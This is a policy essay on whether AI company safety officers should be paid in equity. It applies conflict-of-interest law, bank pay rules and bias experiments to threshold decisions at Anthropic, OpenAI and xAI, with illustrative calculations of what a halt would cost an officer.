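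An interest matters only if the decision would have a direct and predictable effect on it, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009). Salaries and job offers can count as interests, as well as shares. In one example, an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency will receive a fixed pension of $500 a month from Waste Management, a company he now has to inspect. He may do the inspection, because nothing suggests that it will affect the company's ability or willingness to pay him. He should still consider whether a reasonable person would question his impartiality, which is a separate and looser standard.

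Unlike the SEC rule, federal law allows small holdings. An official may take part in a matter involving a particular company if the official, their spouse and their minor children together own no more than $15,000 of publicly traded securities in the companies affected. The limit rises to $25,000 when the total includes companies that are affected but not directly involved. An example in the guidance is an adviser who reviews a new cancer drug while owning $20,000 of stock in the maker of its only rival, so stock in a competitor counts too.

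At Anthropic's offer price, $15,000 would buy 180 shares. When the stock opened at $111.50 the next day, those shares were worth $20,070, and an official who owned them would have had to stop work on matters involving Anthropic, sell some of them or get a waiver. The exemption would not cover OpenAI stock, because it isn't publicly traded. The guidance's definition of a security also doesn't include stock options or RSUs, so the exemption would not cover the equity that AI companies commonly grant to staff, even at a listed company.

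Officials with larger interests can ask for a waiver. They must first disclose the interest to the official responsible for their appointment, who must determine in writing that it is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. The agency must give the public that determination on request, except for information exempt from disclosure. An AI company could copy this procedure even if every candidate had some financial interest. Someone other than the safety officer would decide in advance whether the officer's holdings were acceptable, and outsiders could read the reasons.

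### Applying the tests

The table applies the four grades to three real people and three hypothetical ones. It also applies the SEC rule and section 208 to threshold calls, although neither covers them. Delaware's test isn't in the table because all six would probably pass it. A typical threshold call wouldn't give any of them a benefit that Delaware law clearly counts as a material interest.

| Person | Strictest grade met | SEC auditor rule | Section 208 |
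| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | No equity | Fails, because he works for the company | Fails, because his employer's interest counts as his |
| Holden Karnofsky, Anthropic employee married to its president | None | Fails on his wife's shares and his job | Fails on his wife's shares and his employer's interest |
| Dan Hendrycks, adviser to xAI at $1 a year | No income, if $1 counts as nothing | Depends on whether the post counts as employment | Probably passes |
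| Former employee with 1,000 vested Anthropic shares | None | Fails until the shares are sold | Fails until the holding falls to $15,000 |
| Employee who has pledged all their shares to charity but not yet given them | None | Fails | Fails |
| Salaried safety officer with no equity or related family investments | No direct or family interest | Fails, because of the job | Fails, because the employer's interest counts |

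Altman, who holds the position that matters most for threshold decisions at OpenAI, already meets the loosest definition. OpenAI said in October 2025 that he would receive no stake in the restructured company (Sophia 2025, *OpenAI says CEO Altman will not get a stake*). He still had none in February 2026 and was earning about $76,000 a year, according to Fore (2026), *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*.

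But in 2024 the Wall Street Journal valued his other investments, in more than 400 companies, at no less than $2.8 billion, as Sherry recounted in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. He owned 7.6 per cent of Reddit, which had made a deal with OpenAI. He had also invested $375 million in Helion, a fusion energy company whose board he chaired and which was discussing a deal with OpenAI. OpenAI said that he had not led the Reddit talks, and the Journal reported that he had recused himself from the Helion talks.

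Under Delaware's test, Altman would probably have a conflict if he voted on a contract with Helion, because he would gain in a way that OpenAI's other stockholders would not. A director with a billion dollars of OpenAI stock would probably not have one when deciding whether a model had crossed a safety threshold. For someone worried about dangerous models, the stock is usually the more serious problem, since that decision is likely to affect its value more directly. Altman's outside investments could still matter, for example if a long pause reduced OpenAI's demand for electricity and so lowered Helion's value.

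Someone with no equity may also expect to receive some later. In September 2024, Bloomberg's sources said that OpenAI might grant Altman a 7 per cent stake (Smith, 2024, *Sam Altman could be in for a massive payday*). Altman denied that he would receive a huge stake. At the March 2026 valuation, 7 per cent of OpenAI would be worth about $60 billion. A safety officer who expected even a tiny fraction of such a grant would have a reason to please the people who could award it, and a rule that covered only current holdings would not address that incentive.

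When Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, his wife, Daniela Amodei, already owned a founder's stake in it. He has sold Anthropic shares of his own, so he wouldn't meet even the loosest grade. But if he had refused all equity when he joined, his household would still have gained or lost many millions of dollars with the share price. The SEC rule, section 208 and the standard that Anthropic sets for its outside reviewers would all count his wife's shares against him.

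Delaware's test also counts family relationships, but only those with a person who has a material interest in the decision. His wife's stock alone would probably not create a conflict for him under that test, because all stockholders gain from a higher share price, as she does.

Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky disclosed that his wife had pledged 80 per cent of her equity in the company to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding. He said that he often opened meetings by mentioning the conflict, and that he might only give advice, without formal powers, or decide that he could not work on safety standards at all. Disclosure lets colleagues discount his advice, which helps when he is one adviser among several but would help less if he made the decision himself. Mathews and Goldman also report that he was once roommates with Dario Amodei, his brother-in-law and Anthropic's chief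 executive, a connection that would remain even if the family sold every share.

Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, comes closest to having no financial interest. He began advising Elon Musk on AI safety when Musk founded xAI in 2023. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, November 2024) reported that he received $1 a year from xAI and $12 a year from Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and had no equity in either. A delay at xAI would therefore not have reduced his pay.

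Earlier that year, however, critics had accused him of a conflict of interest over a California safety bill that he helped to draft. He had invested in Gray Swan AI, which makes tools for auditing AI models, and the critics said the bill would create demand for such tools. He promised to sell the stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The investment had given him a financial interest in stricter regulation while he held no stake in a frontier developer, so a company that checked only for its own shares would not have found it.

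Hendrycks has also argued publicly for years that AI could be catastrophically dangerous, and a threshold call could support or undermine that view. Under the strictest definition he has a personal stake, as would anyone with a known opinion on AI risk. Excluding everyone with such opinions would be unwise, because they include many of the people who understand the subject best. Hendrycks was also an adviser to xAI, and it is easier to work for $1 a year as an adviser than in a full-time job with responsibility for stopping a model.

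A former employee with vested shares has no manager at the company and no salary to lose, but the shares are worth as much as if the person still worked there. A former employee with 1,000 Anthropic shares, worth $83,000 at the offer price, could not audit the company and would need a waiver to make official decisions about it in a federal job. This problem will be common because former staff often have the expertise that an outside evaluator or a regulator needs.

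The obvious way to remove the financial interest is to sell the shares, though a lock-up may delay the sale. A company could also replace the shares with a fixed sum payable in instalments. Rule 2-01 similarly requires that when a former audit partner takes a senior accounting job at a client, any money still owed to them by their old firm be a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the old firm's profits. A former AI employee with a fixed claim on a trillion-dollar company would have little financial reason to care whether one model was late, just as the engineer with the fixed pension had little reason to protect Waste Management.

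A person who has promised all their shares to charity still owns them but expects to gain nothing personally from a higher price. If the promise isn't binding, they can change their mind, and any test based on share ownership will still count the shares. If they have irrevocably transferred the shares, their own wealth no longer depends on the price, although they may still want the charity to have more money. Under Section 208, an official who is a trustee of the charity would have to treat its investments as their own interest, while a donor with no role in running it would not.

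Partial pledges can also be misleading, because the remaining stake may be enormous. Someone who has promised 80 per cent of a $1 billion stake still has $200 million, and would lose $10 million if the share price fell 5 per cent. That is 50 times what an officer with $4 million of stock and no pledge would lose.

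## Whether equity distorts safety judgements

The auditor's rule and the federal conflict-of-interest statute restrict ownership in advance, so nobody has to prove that a particular shareholding changed a particular judgement. A company that wants to keep paying its safety officer in shares can fairly ask for more evidence than that. The argument that equity distorts threshold calls has three premises and a conclusion:

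1. A halt to training or release lowers the value of the company.
2. The safety officer's equity loses value with it.
3. People's judgements drift towards their interests, often without their noticing.
4. Officers who hold equity will therefore tend to understate risk.

The argument concerns an officer who reads ambiguous test results and sincerely concludes that the model is below the threshold, but would have concluded otherwise without the shares. Colleagues can't catch this officer lying, because the officer believes the conclusion. An officer could also judge the risk correctly and keep quiet to protect their money, but the argument doesn't depend on such dishonesty.

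### How far a halt would lower the share price

Anthropic has given investors reason to think a long halt would be expensive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi writes that the company told them its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. On that reading, an officer who stopped this work by declaring the AI research threshold crossed would be stopping what investors are paying for.

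Anthropic must also pay large bills whether or not a model is on sale. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) put its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, at $70.7 billion for the year to September 2027 alone. But the company held $95.6 billion in cash at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026), so a pause of a few weeks would not threaten its survival.

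Nobody has measured how far a safety halt moves a frontier developer's share price, since Anthropic listed only recently and OpenAI hasn't listed, but reactions to other news give a rough sense of scale. thezvi estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic lost about 4 per cent of its value when it reported disappointing quarterly revenue shortly before listing. *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the stock was about 10 per cent below its previous close on its second day of trading, during a wider sell-off of AI companies.

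A 10 per cent fall is reasonable for a worked example, since the stock fell that far in a day without any news about safety. A short delay might lower the price much less, because customers who wait two weeks for a model may still buy it. Investors might even welcome an announcement that a model is dangerously capable, since it would show that the company has built something powerful.

Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown did not deter investors. He wrote in September that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and two months later Anthropic sold its shares above the price range it first proposed. But a slowdown that binds every company would not leave Anthropic behind its rivals, and thezvi reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. A safety officer's halt would usually apply to one company, and would cost that company more than an industry-wide slowdown.

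### What one decision could cost an officer

Suppose a safety officer at Anthropic holds options on 100,000 shares with an exercise price of $2.89, the mid-2026 average. At $74 a share, the middle of the price range in Anthropic's amended filing, the options are worth (74 − 2.89) × 100,000, or about $7.1 million before tax. If the officer halts a model and the share price falls 10 per cent, to $66.60, the options lose $740,000 in value. The holding and the fall are illustrative.

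The officer would lose that sum only if their warning actually caused the halt. If the chief executive would have stopped the model anyway, or would ignore the warning, speaking up costs the officer nothing through their equity. The expected cost of a warning is therefore:

number of shares × share price × expected fall × chance that the warning is decisive

The chance that the warning is decisive is the amount by which it raises the probability of a halt. The table shows how the cost changes with each factor, again using illustrative figures, with a price of $74 and an exercise price of $2.89.

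| Options held | Paper gain | Loss from a 2% fall | Loss from a 10% fall | Loss from a 30% fall | Expected loss from a 10% fall if the warning has a 1 in 4 chance of deciding it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $711,000 | $14,800 | $74,000 | $222,000 | $18,500 |
| 100,000 | $7.1 million | $148,000 | $740,000 | $2.2 million | $185,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $71.1 million | $1.5 million | $7.4 million | $22.2 million | $1.85 million |

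A holding of $7.1 million may be modest for an Anthropic employee. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports a model-based estimate by Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, that as many as 2,800 staff, just over half the workforce, hold more than $10 million each. But Sacra, a research firm that also used a model, estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in vested equity.

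Senior people can have far more at stake. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, sold 830,000 shares on 27 November 2026 for about $75 million, according to his SEC *Form 4* (2026). He still directly held about 2 million shares or share units, and options on another 11.1 million shares. A 10 per cent fall from $90, the price at which he sold most of the 830,000 shares, would cost him more than $100 million on paper. Rao isn't a safety officer, but a halt would affect colleagues like him, and the safety officer would have to face them afterwards.

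Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. If Jared Kaplan is still the Responsible Scaling Officer, a 10 per cent fall would cost him about $2 billion, or $400 million if he no longer counts the 80 per cent that the founders have pledged to charity as his own. But we can't tell from the number of dollars at stake how strongly they affect someone's judgement. Either loss would hardly change how a billionaire lives, while a junior evaluator who lost $74,000 might have to put off buying a house.

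Giving a safety officer real power to stop a model, which most critics of the present arrangements want, raises the officer's expected financial loss from using it, because the officer's objection is more likely to be decisive. Each member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is one adviser among several, and the chief executive can overrule them all, so one member's warning may have only a small chance of being decisive. Anthropic's officer shares the final decision with the chief executive and probably has a much larger chance.

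The loss also depends on when the officer can sell. An officer subject to Anthropic's lock-up loses little from a delay in December if the price has recovered by the time they can sell in the spring. But the same officer has a strong interest in avoiding bad news just before that date, and would lose money from a long halt at either time.

### When equity rewards caution

An officer who owns shares also loses money if a dangerous model causes a disaster. According to Mint, the first of the 88 risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus concerns harmful actions by its own models, so the company told investors that a safety failure could damage the business.

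Suppose a halt would cut the share price by 10 per cent and a disaster after release would cut it by 80 per cent. On average, the officer would lose more from a release than from a halt only if the chance of disaster were above 12.5 per cent (10 ÷ 80). Most people would want a company to stop a model long before the chance of a mass-casualty accident reached one in eight. At a 1 per cent chance of disaster, halting the model would cost the officer 10 per cent of their holding's value, compared with an average of 0.8 per cent for releasing it.

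An officer can lose no more than the value of their shares, however terrible the disaster, so a halt is in their financial interest only if the chance of disaster is greater than the fraction of the share price that the halt would wipe out. If a halt would lower the share price by 2 per cent and a disaster would lower it by 80 per cent, the break-even chance of disaster is 2.5 per cent. Equity therefore gives an officer good financial reason to agree to a short delay over a serious danger, but little to stop a valuable model indefinitely because of a small chance of catastrophe.

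Equity is most useful as an incentive to prevent failures that are fairly likely and would embarrass the company, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. An officer who expects a 40 per cent chance of an incident that would cut the share price by a quarter has a financial reason to accept a halt that would cut it by 5 per cent. Equity is less useful for the rarer and much worse cases that safety frameworks mainly exist to address.

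### Experiments on biased judgement

There is good experimental evidence that people's judgements shift towards their own interests, though none of the experiments involved AI or gave anyone shares in a real company.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman gave participants information about a company that was up for sale and asked what it was worth. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor who worked for one of them. The participants gave a public valuation and a private one, which was rewarded for accuracy. The auditors' valuations favoured their clients even in private. The researchers concluded that the participants believed their biased valuations, because people who were slanting their public figures on purpose should have corrected them when they were rewarded for accuracy.

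Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore had described an experiment of the same design in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). The sellers' auditors gave private estimates that were on average 30 per cent higher than those of the buyers' auditors, although everyone had read the same information. In another test, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous pieces of accounting. Half imagined that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and the others imagined working for a firm that did business with it. The first group was about 30 per cent more likely to approve the company's accounting.

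*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Pairs of participants read the same case materials, with one playing the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each guessed what the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess, and the pair then tried to agree on a settlement. Delay cost both participants money.

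When participants knew their role before reading the case, the motorcyclists' guesses of the award averaged $18,555 more than the drivers', and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their role only after reading, the gap was $6,936 and 6 per cent failed to settle. So most of the bias seems to have arisen while people were reading the evidence. This suggests that selling shares the week before a threshold decision would be too late for a safety officer, who would already have spent months reading test results as a shareholder.

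In a further experiment, some participants read a description of this bias before they bargained. This didn't narrow the gap, because they expected the other side to be biased but not themselves. Others had to list the weaknesses in their own case, which cut the gap from $21,783 to $4,674 and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35 per cent to 4 per cent. An AI company could copy the second method by requiring the officer to write out the best case for a halt before deciding against one.

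That would cost a company almost nothing. Anthropic already has other staff criticise its draft Risk Reports, which may serve part of the same purpose. But most of those critics also hold Anthropic equity. Reviewers who all gain from the same conclusion can easily make the same mistake, so they are less likely to correct one another than reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated.

Another limitation of the experiments is that Moore and his colleagues biased people by assigning them a side, without giving them a large sum of money to protect. A real stake of $740,000 might bias people more. But if belonging to one side is enough to bias people, an officer who gives up all their equity and still works for the company will keep some of the bias. The results are stronger evidence for using outsiders than for paying insiders in cash.

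We also can't estimate the size of the effect in an AI company from these studies. The participants mostly worked on unfamiliar problems for a few dollars, and they didn't have to defend their answers to expert colleagues for years afterwards. The researchers also deliberately chose ambiguous cases, so their results apply best to threshold decisions that specialists could reasonably make either way.

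### Why disclosure may not help

A company might keep paying its safety officer in equity and disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants called estimators guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers, who could examine the jar closely, gave each estimator a suggested figure.

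Advisers who earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about the conflict, and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not by enough. They guessed about $18 on average, compared with about $17 for those who didn't know, and they earned less.

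The researchers proposed two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. They may have felt that listeners who had been warned had only themselves to blame if they were misled, and they may have inflated their figures to offset the discount they expected listeners to apply. A safety officer could react the same way by understating risk. Once everyone at a meeting knows that the officer owns $7 million of stock, the officer may feel free to argue for release and leave the others to correct for the conflict of interest.

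The coin experiment is a poor match in one respect, because its advisers could mislead on purpose and had no reputation to protect. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later found, in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led more of them to avoid it. Disclosure may therefore work better if the officer can decline equity without losing pay. If the company offers no alternative, disclosure mostly leaves listeners to guess how far to adjust for the officer's stake.

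### Equity as a costly signal

Some people argue that a safety officer should hold as much equity as everyone else. A warning from such an officer would cost them money, so colleagues have good reason to take it seriously. Economists call this a costly signal, which persuades because someone who didn't mean it would be unwilling to pay for it. An officer with nothing to lose could raise an alarm out of excessive caution or to win approval from outside critics.

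Engineers may also listen more readily to a colleague who is paid the same way and shares their hopes for the company than to someone the company has set apart as an inspector. Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI probably drew more attention because he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth.

But the cost that makes a warning more credible also makes warnings rarer. This table uses invented figures to show the trade-off for 100 borderline models, of which 10 are actually dangerous.

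| | Officer paid in cash | Officer paid in equity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models the officer warns about | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Safe models the officer warns about by mistake | 18 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| Chance that a warning is right | 9 in 27, or 33% | 6 in 8, or 75% |
| Dangerous models among those the officer clears | 1 in 73, or 1.4% | 4 in 92, or 4.3% |

The equity-paid officer's warnings are more than twice as likely to be right as the cash-paid officer's. But the equity-paid officer lets through four dangerous models, compared with one for the cash-paid officer. Most threshold decisions end in approval, so the public usually has to rely on an officer's approval. Equity makes that approval less reliable, because approving a model costs the officer no money.

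Whether a safety officer should hold equity depends on why companies fail to stop dangerous models. If officers usually raise the alarm and executives ignore them, equity may be worthwhile even if it leads officers to miss some dangers, because a warning is more persuasive when the officer stands to lose money by giving it. If officers talk themselves out of raising the alarm, that added persuasiveness doesn't help. A well-designed safety framework would reduce the need for persuasion by fixing in advance what the company must do when a model crosses a threshold. Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's fully does this.

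A company could also have an evaluator with equity make the first report and an officer without equity make the decision. A warning from the evaluator would still carry extra weight because it would go against their financial interest, but their approval wouldn't settle the matter.

### What happened inside the companies

No published study has measured whether equity changes safety judgements inside AI companies. The available evidence is a few public decisions, none with a comparison group, and people's accounts of their own motives.

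OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show at least that staff equity doesn't always keep a company from stopping a model. They are weaker evidence of how often staff with shares fail to stop one, because outsiders mostly hear about the models a company does stop. If a safety officer interpreted a borderline result too generously, the mistake would probably never become news.

OpenAI is also a complicated example, because Sam Altman, who has the final say there, holds no stake in the company. Its advisers are employees and presumably hold stock, but the public can't tell whether they pressed for the pauses or just went along with them. If Altman pressed for them, the episode would be weak evidence about people who hold equity and some evidence in favour of having a chief executive who doesn't.

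Amodei, whose stake in Anthropic is worth more than $20 billion, has argued publicly for a slower pace. On the day of the listing, he also promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may be entirely sincere, but the bargaining experiments are a reason not to treat sincerity as a safeguard, since people who knew about the bias still expected to escape it.

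Many safety staff hold strong views that run against their financial interest. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic's research staff in September and joined a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, Hindustan Times reported. Others took safety jobs because they already thought AI could be catastrophic, and they may worry about the danger more than an unbiased judge would. Equity might offset part of that bias, but nobody can be sure that the two biases are equal. The people most willing to give up money over their concerns are also more likely to resign, as Coxon and Kokotajlo did, which leaves the decision to those who stay.

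A company could directly test whether equity distorts safety judgements by giving the same anonymised test results to two groups of specialists with similar training, one with equity in the company and one without, and asking each person whether the model had crossed the threshold. If the shareholders cleared ambiguous models more often, the gap would give an estimate of the bias, although some of it may arise because people who refuse equity are more cautious to begin with. Randomly offering some new evaluators cash instead of stock would deal with that problem, but few companies have enough evaluators to give a clear result.

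## How other industries pay their risk officers

Many other industries have long had people whose job includes turning down profitable business. A bank's risk manager can block a trade, a government scientist can oppose a new drug, and an environmental auditor can report that a factory breaks the pollution limit. Lawmakers and regulators have tried several ways to keep these people's financial interests from affecting their decisions, and researchers have studied some of the results.

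### Pay rules for bank control staff

A bank's control staff are the risk managers, compliance officers and internal auditors who check the work of its lenders and traders. Regulators concluded that pay had helped cause the financial crisis that began in 2007. Banks had paid large bonuses for quick profits on deals whose losses emerged later, and their risk managers had often failed to restrain the people earning those bonuses.

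Regulators set out their response in the Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009). The forum, an international group of financial authorities, became the Financial Stability Board (FSB) soon afterwards. Under the third of its nine principles, a bank must give control staff independence and authority, and pay them in a way that is "independent of the business areas they oversee" and suits the importance of their role. The forum warned that risk managers lose independence if their pay depends heavily on short-term results. It also warned that if a bank pays them too little, it may attract weaker people, and their authority may suffer.

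The EU wrote this principle into its capital requirements directive, the law that governs how authorities supervise banks. The rule is in Article 92, in the part headed *Title VII Prudential Supervision*. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, has nearly the same rule in its PRA Rulebook. Taken together with the forum's principles, the rules work like this:

1. The board, rather than the chief executive, oversees the pay system for the whole bank.
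2. The bank gives control staff objectives that concern their own work, such as catching errors in traders' valuations.
3. The bank pays them for meeting those objectives, whatever profits the business areas they check have made.
4. A committee of the board directly oversees the pay of the most senior risk and compliance officers.
5. In Britain, the bank must also pay control staff enough to attract qualified and experienced people.

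The FSB added in September 2009 that pay committee members should be able to exercise competent and independent judgement about the incentives that pay creates.

If a risk manager refuses a trade that would have earned one trading desk $20 million, the traders' bonuses shrink because their desk earned less. The risk manager's bonus depends on how well they did the review, so the refusal doesn't directly reduce it.

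An AI company could copy the fourth step, board oversight of risk officers' pay, without changing anyone's equity. At OpenAI, for example, a board committee would oversee the pay of the Safety Advisory Group's senior members, so the chief executive, who appoints them, could not quietly use it to reward or punish them.

But the bank rules do not make a risk manager financially disinterested. The forum lets banks pay staff in a mix of cash and equity that varies with the job, as long as the bank can explain the mix. It also wants banks to link the size of the bonus pool to the performance of the whole firm. Article 94 of the EU directive goes further and requires banks to pay senior and risk-taking staff, including senior control staff, at least half of their bonuses in shares or similar instruments, with exceptions for smaller banks and small bonuses. Lawmakers wanted these people to lose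 money if a deal went wrong years later. A European bank's chief risk officer may therefore have to take shares in the bank.

This matters less at a large bank because one refusal rarely has much effect on the whole firm. Suppose a division earns a tenth of a bank's profits, and a risk manager's refusal cuts the division's profits by 10 per cent. If the share price follows profits, a risk manager with $1 million of shares loses about $10,000. A safety officer with $1 million of stock in a company that sells little besides AI models would lose about $100,000 if halting a release cut the company's profits by 10 per cent. An AI company could comply fully with the bank rule and still give its safety officer a strong financial interest in releasing models, because the business area the officer oversees is nearly the whole company.

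Banks also made these changes together, under pressure from their supervisors. The forum reported that many in the industry doubted a bank could reform its pay alone, because competition for staff would eventually force it back to the usual practice. It therefore asked regulators around the world to examine pay as part of ordinary supervision. AI companies compete at least as hard for staff, and no regulator is known to examine their pay in this way.

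### Studies of bank risk managers

The best-known study of whether strong risk managers make banks safer is by Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They examined 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007. They scored each company's risk management every year from 1994 to 2009, using six measures:

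- whether it had a chief risk officer responsible for risks across the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the company's five highest-paid executives
- the officer's pay, excluding stock and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
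- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the companies

They combined these into one index with principal component analysis, which weights the measures so that the index captures as much of their shared variation as possible. They then compared the index with tail risk, which they defined as the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7 per cent.

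Companies with stronger risk management had lower tail risk the following year. An increase of one standard deviation in the risk management index was associated with a fall in tail risk of 5.4 to 13.2 per cent, depending on the statistical model, which would take the average from 4.7 to between 4.4 and 4.1. Companies with high scores in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better returns in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008.

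This doesn't prove that the risk managers reduced the risk, because a cautious bank might both avoid risky loans and hire a powerful risk manager. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in culture. They also predicted each company's score from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk management around the time of the 1998 Russian financial crisis, since changes at other companies shouldn't reflect that company's own appetite for risk. Stronger risk management was still linked to lower tail risk in both tests. But Ellul and Yerramilli think it likely that companies sometimes become more cautious and strengthen their controls at the same time.

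Having a chief risk officer was clearly not enough to prevent the financial crisis. The share of the companies with one rose from 40 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent by 2008, the worst year of the crisis. US law has since required larger banks to appoint one. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, raises the possibility that banks will comply but treat the requirement as a nuisance. An AI company could appoint a safety officer and treat the role the same way.

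Ellul and Yerramilli also found that the companies that suffered most in 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade than other companies, and did not strengthen it any faster. This is a reason to doubt that an accident at an AI company would by itself lead to lasting reform.

The study is only weak evidence that paying a risk officer more makes a bank safer. When Ellul and Yerramilli tested the pay ratio separately, companies with higher ratios had lower tail risk, but the link was not statistically significant when they compared each company with itself over time. In the crisis years, a higher pay ratio was associated mainly with higher profits, while fewer bad loans and lower tail risk were associated mainly with better board oversight.

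The pay figures were also rough, because listed companies had to disclose the pay of only their five highest-paid executives, and the risk officer was one of them in 20.5 per cent of cases. In the other cases, the researchers usually based the ratio on the fifth-highest-paid executive's pay and subtracted one percentage point. If a company had no risk officer, they used the chief financial officer's pay when it was available.

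Even perfect data couldn't show whether shares make risk officers less careful, because the ratio leaves out the officer's stock and options. Two risk officers with $1 million salaries would have the same ratio if their chief executives earned the same, even if one had no shares and the other had $10 million of them. The ratio would also mean very little at OpenAI. The average risk officer in the study earned about 31 per cent as much as the chief executive, but an OpenAI safety officer on $500,000 would earn more than six times what Sam Altman was paid in early 2026.

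*Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) examines subprime mortgages that lenders made and then sold to investors. A lender that sells a loan has less reason to check that the borrower can repay it, because the buyer will bear most of the loss. The paper finds that stronger risk management departments partly offset this problem.

According to Ellul and Yerramilli, the measure of strength was the risk manager's share of the total pay of the lender's five highest-paid executives. Lenders with higher shares had lower default rates on their mortgages. But their paper also describes a similar measure, from Keys and colleagues, as reflecting the chief financial officer's power, so it may not be specific to risk managers. The measure compares one person's pay with their colleagues', so it doesn't show whether cash or equity led to better decisions.

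Keys and colleagues also found that lending was better when mortgage brokers had to keep some of their own money at stake. This is weak support for giving a safety officer equity, because a broker's money can cover a fair share of the loss from a bad mortgage, while a safety officer's shares could never cover a fair share of the loss from a catastrophe.

*Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards* studies a bank that moved loan officers from fixed salaries to pay based on the volume of loans they made, and reports that the likelihood of default rose by 28 per cent. A loan officer, like a safety officer, has to decide whether something is safe enough to approve, and these officers approved worse loans when approvals earned them money. But pay by volume rewards each approval directly, while a safety officer's shares reward an approval only if it raises the share price. One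 approval could still be worth far more to a safety officer with a lot of stock than to a loan officer.

### Bans on owning shares

Some regulators forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they oversee. The US Food and Drug Administration generally bars employees who must file financial disclosure reports, and their spouses and minor children, from owning shares in companies that do a significant part of their business in products the agency regulates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a list of companies, including owners of nuclear power plants, whose securities many of its staff and their families may not own.

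These bans are stricter than the general federal conflict-of-interest law, which lets an official who owns too many shares keep them and stay out of decisions that affect their value. Recusal would not work well at an agency where many experts owned drug company stock, because too few would be free to review drugs. It would work even less well for a safety officer, whose whole job concerns one company.

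Credit-rating agencies, private companies that judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have a similar rule. Under US securities rules, an agency may not issue a rating if an analyst who took part in it directly owns securities of the company being rated. The rule doesn't stop analysts from owning shares in the agency itself, which earns much of its revenue from the companies it rates. An analyst with agency shares may therefore still lose a little if a client takes its business elsewhere. The ban also doesn't remove the hope of a later job with a client.

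The person who takes the job usually bears the cost of selling, since they may owe tax on their gains and they lose any later rise in the price. US tax law lets federal officials postpone the tax if they get a certificate from the government before the sale and put the money into Treasury securities or diversified funds. An employee of an AI company who sold shares to become its safety officer would not qualify. The government doesn't compensate officials for missed gains, which can be much larger than the tax. For example, someone who sold 10,000 Anthropic shares in the April 2026 tender offer would have missed a further gain of about $571,000 by the time the company listed.

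Bans on owning stock are easier to justify for government staff because they don't affect what the employer pays them. An FDA reviewer who has to give up certain investments still receives their whole salary. An AI company that banned its safety officer from owning its stock would be taking away much of the pay it normally offers for senior jobs, and might have to replace it with something else.

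### Changing who pays the auditor

The strongest evidence that outside auditors become more honest when their incentives change comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported that a plant was breaking the law might lose a customer.

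Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. According to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, the experiment covered 473 plants in the areas of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 plants into the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

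1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, set in advance and high enough to cover their measurements and a modest profit.
3. Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants to check the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

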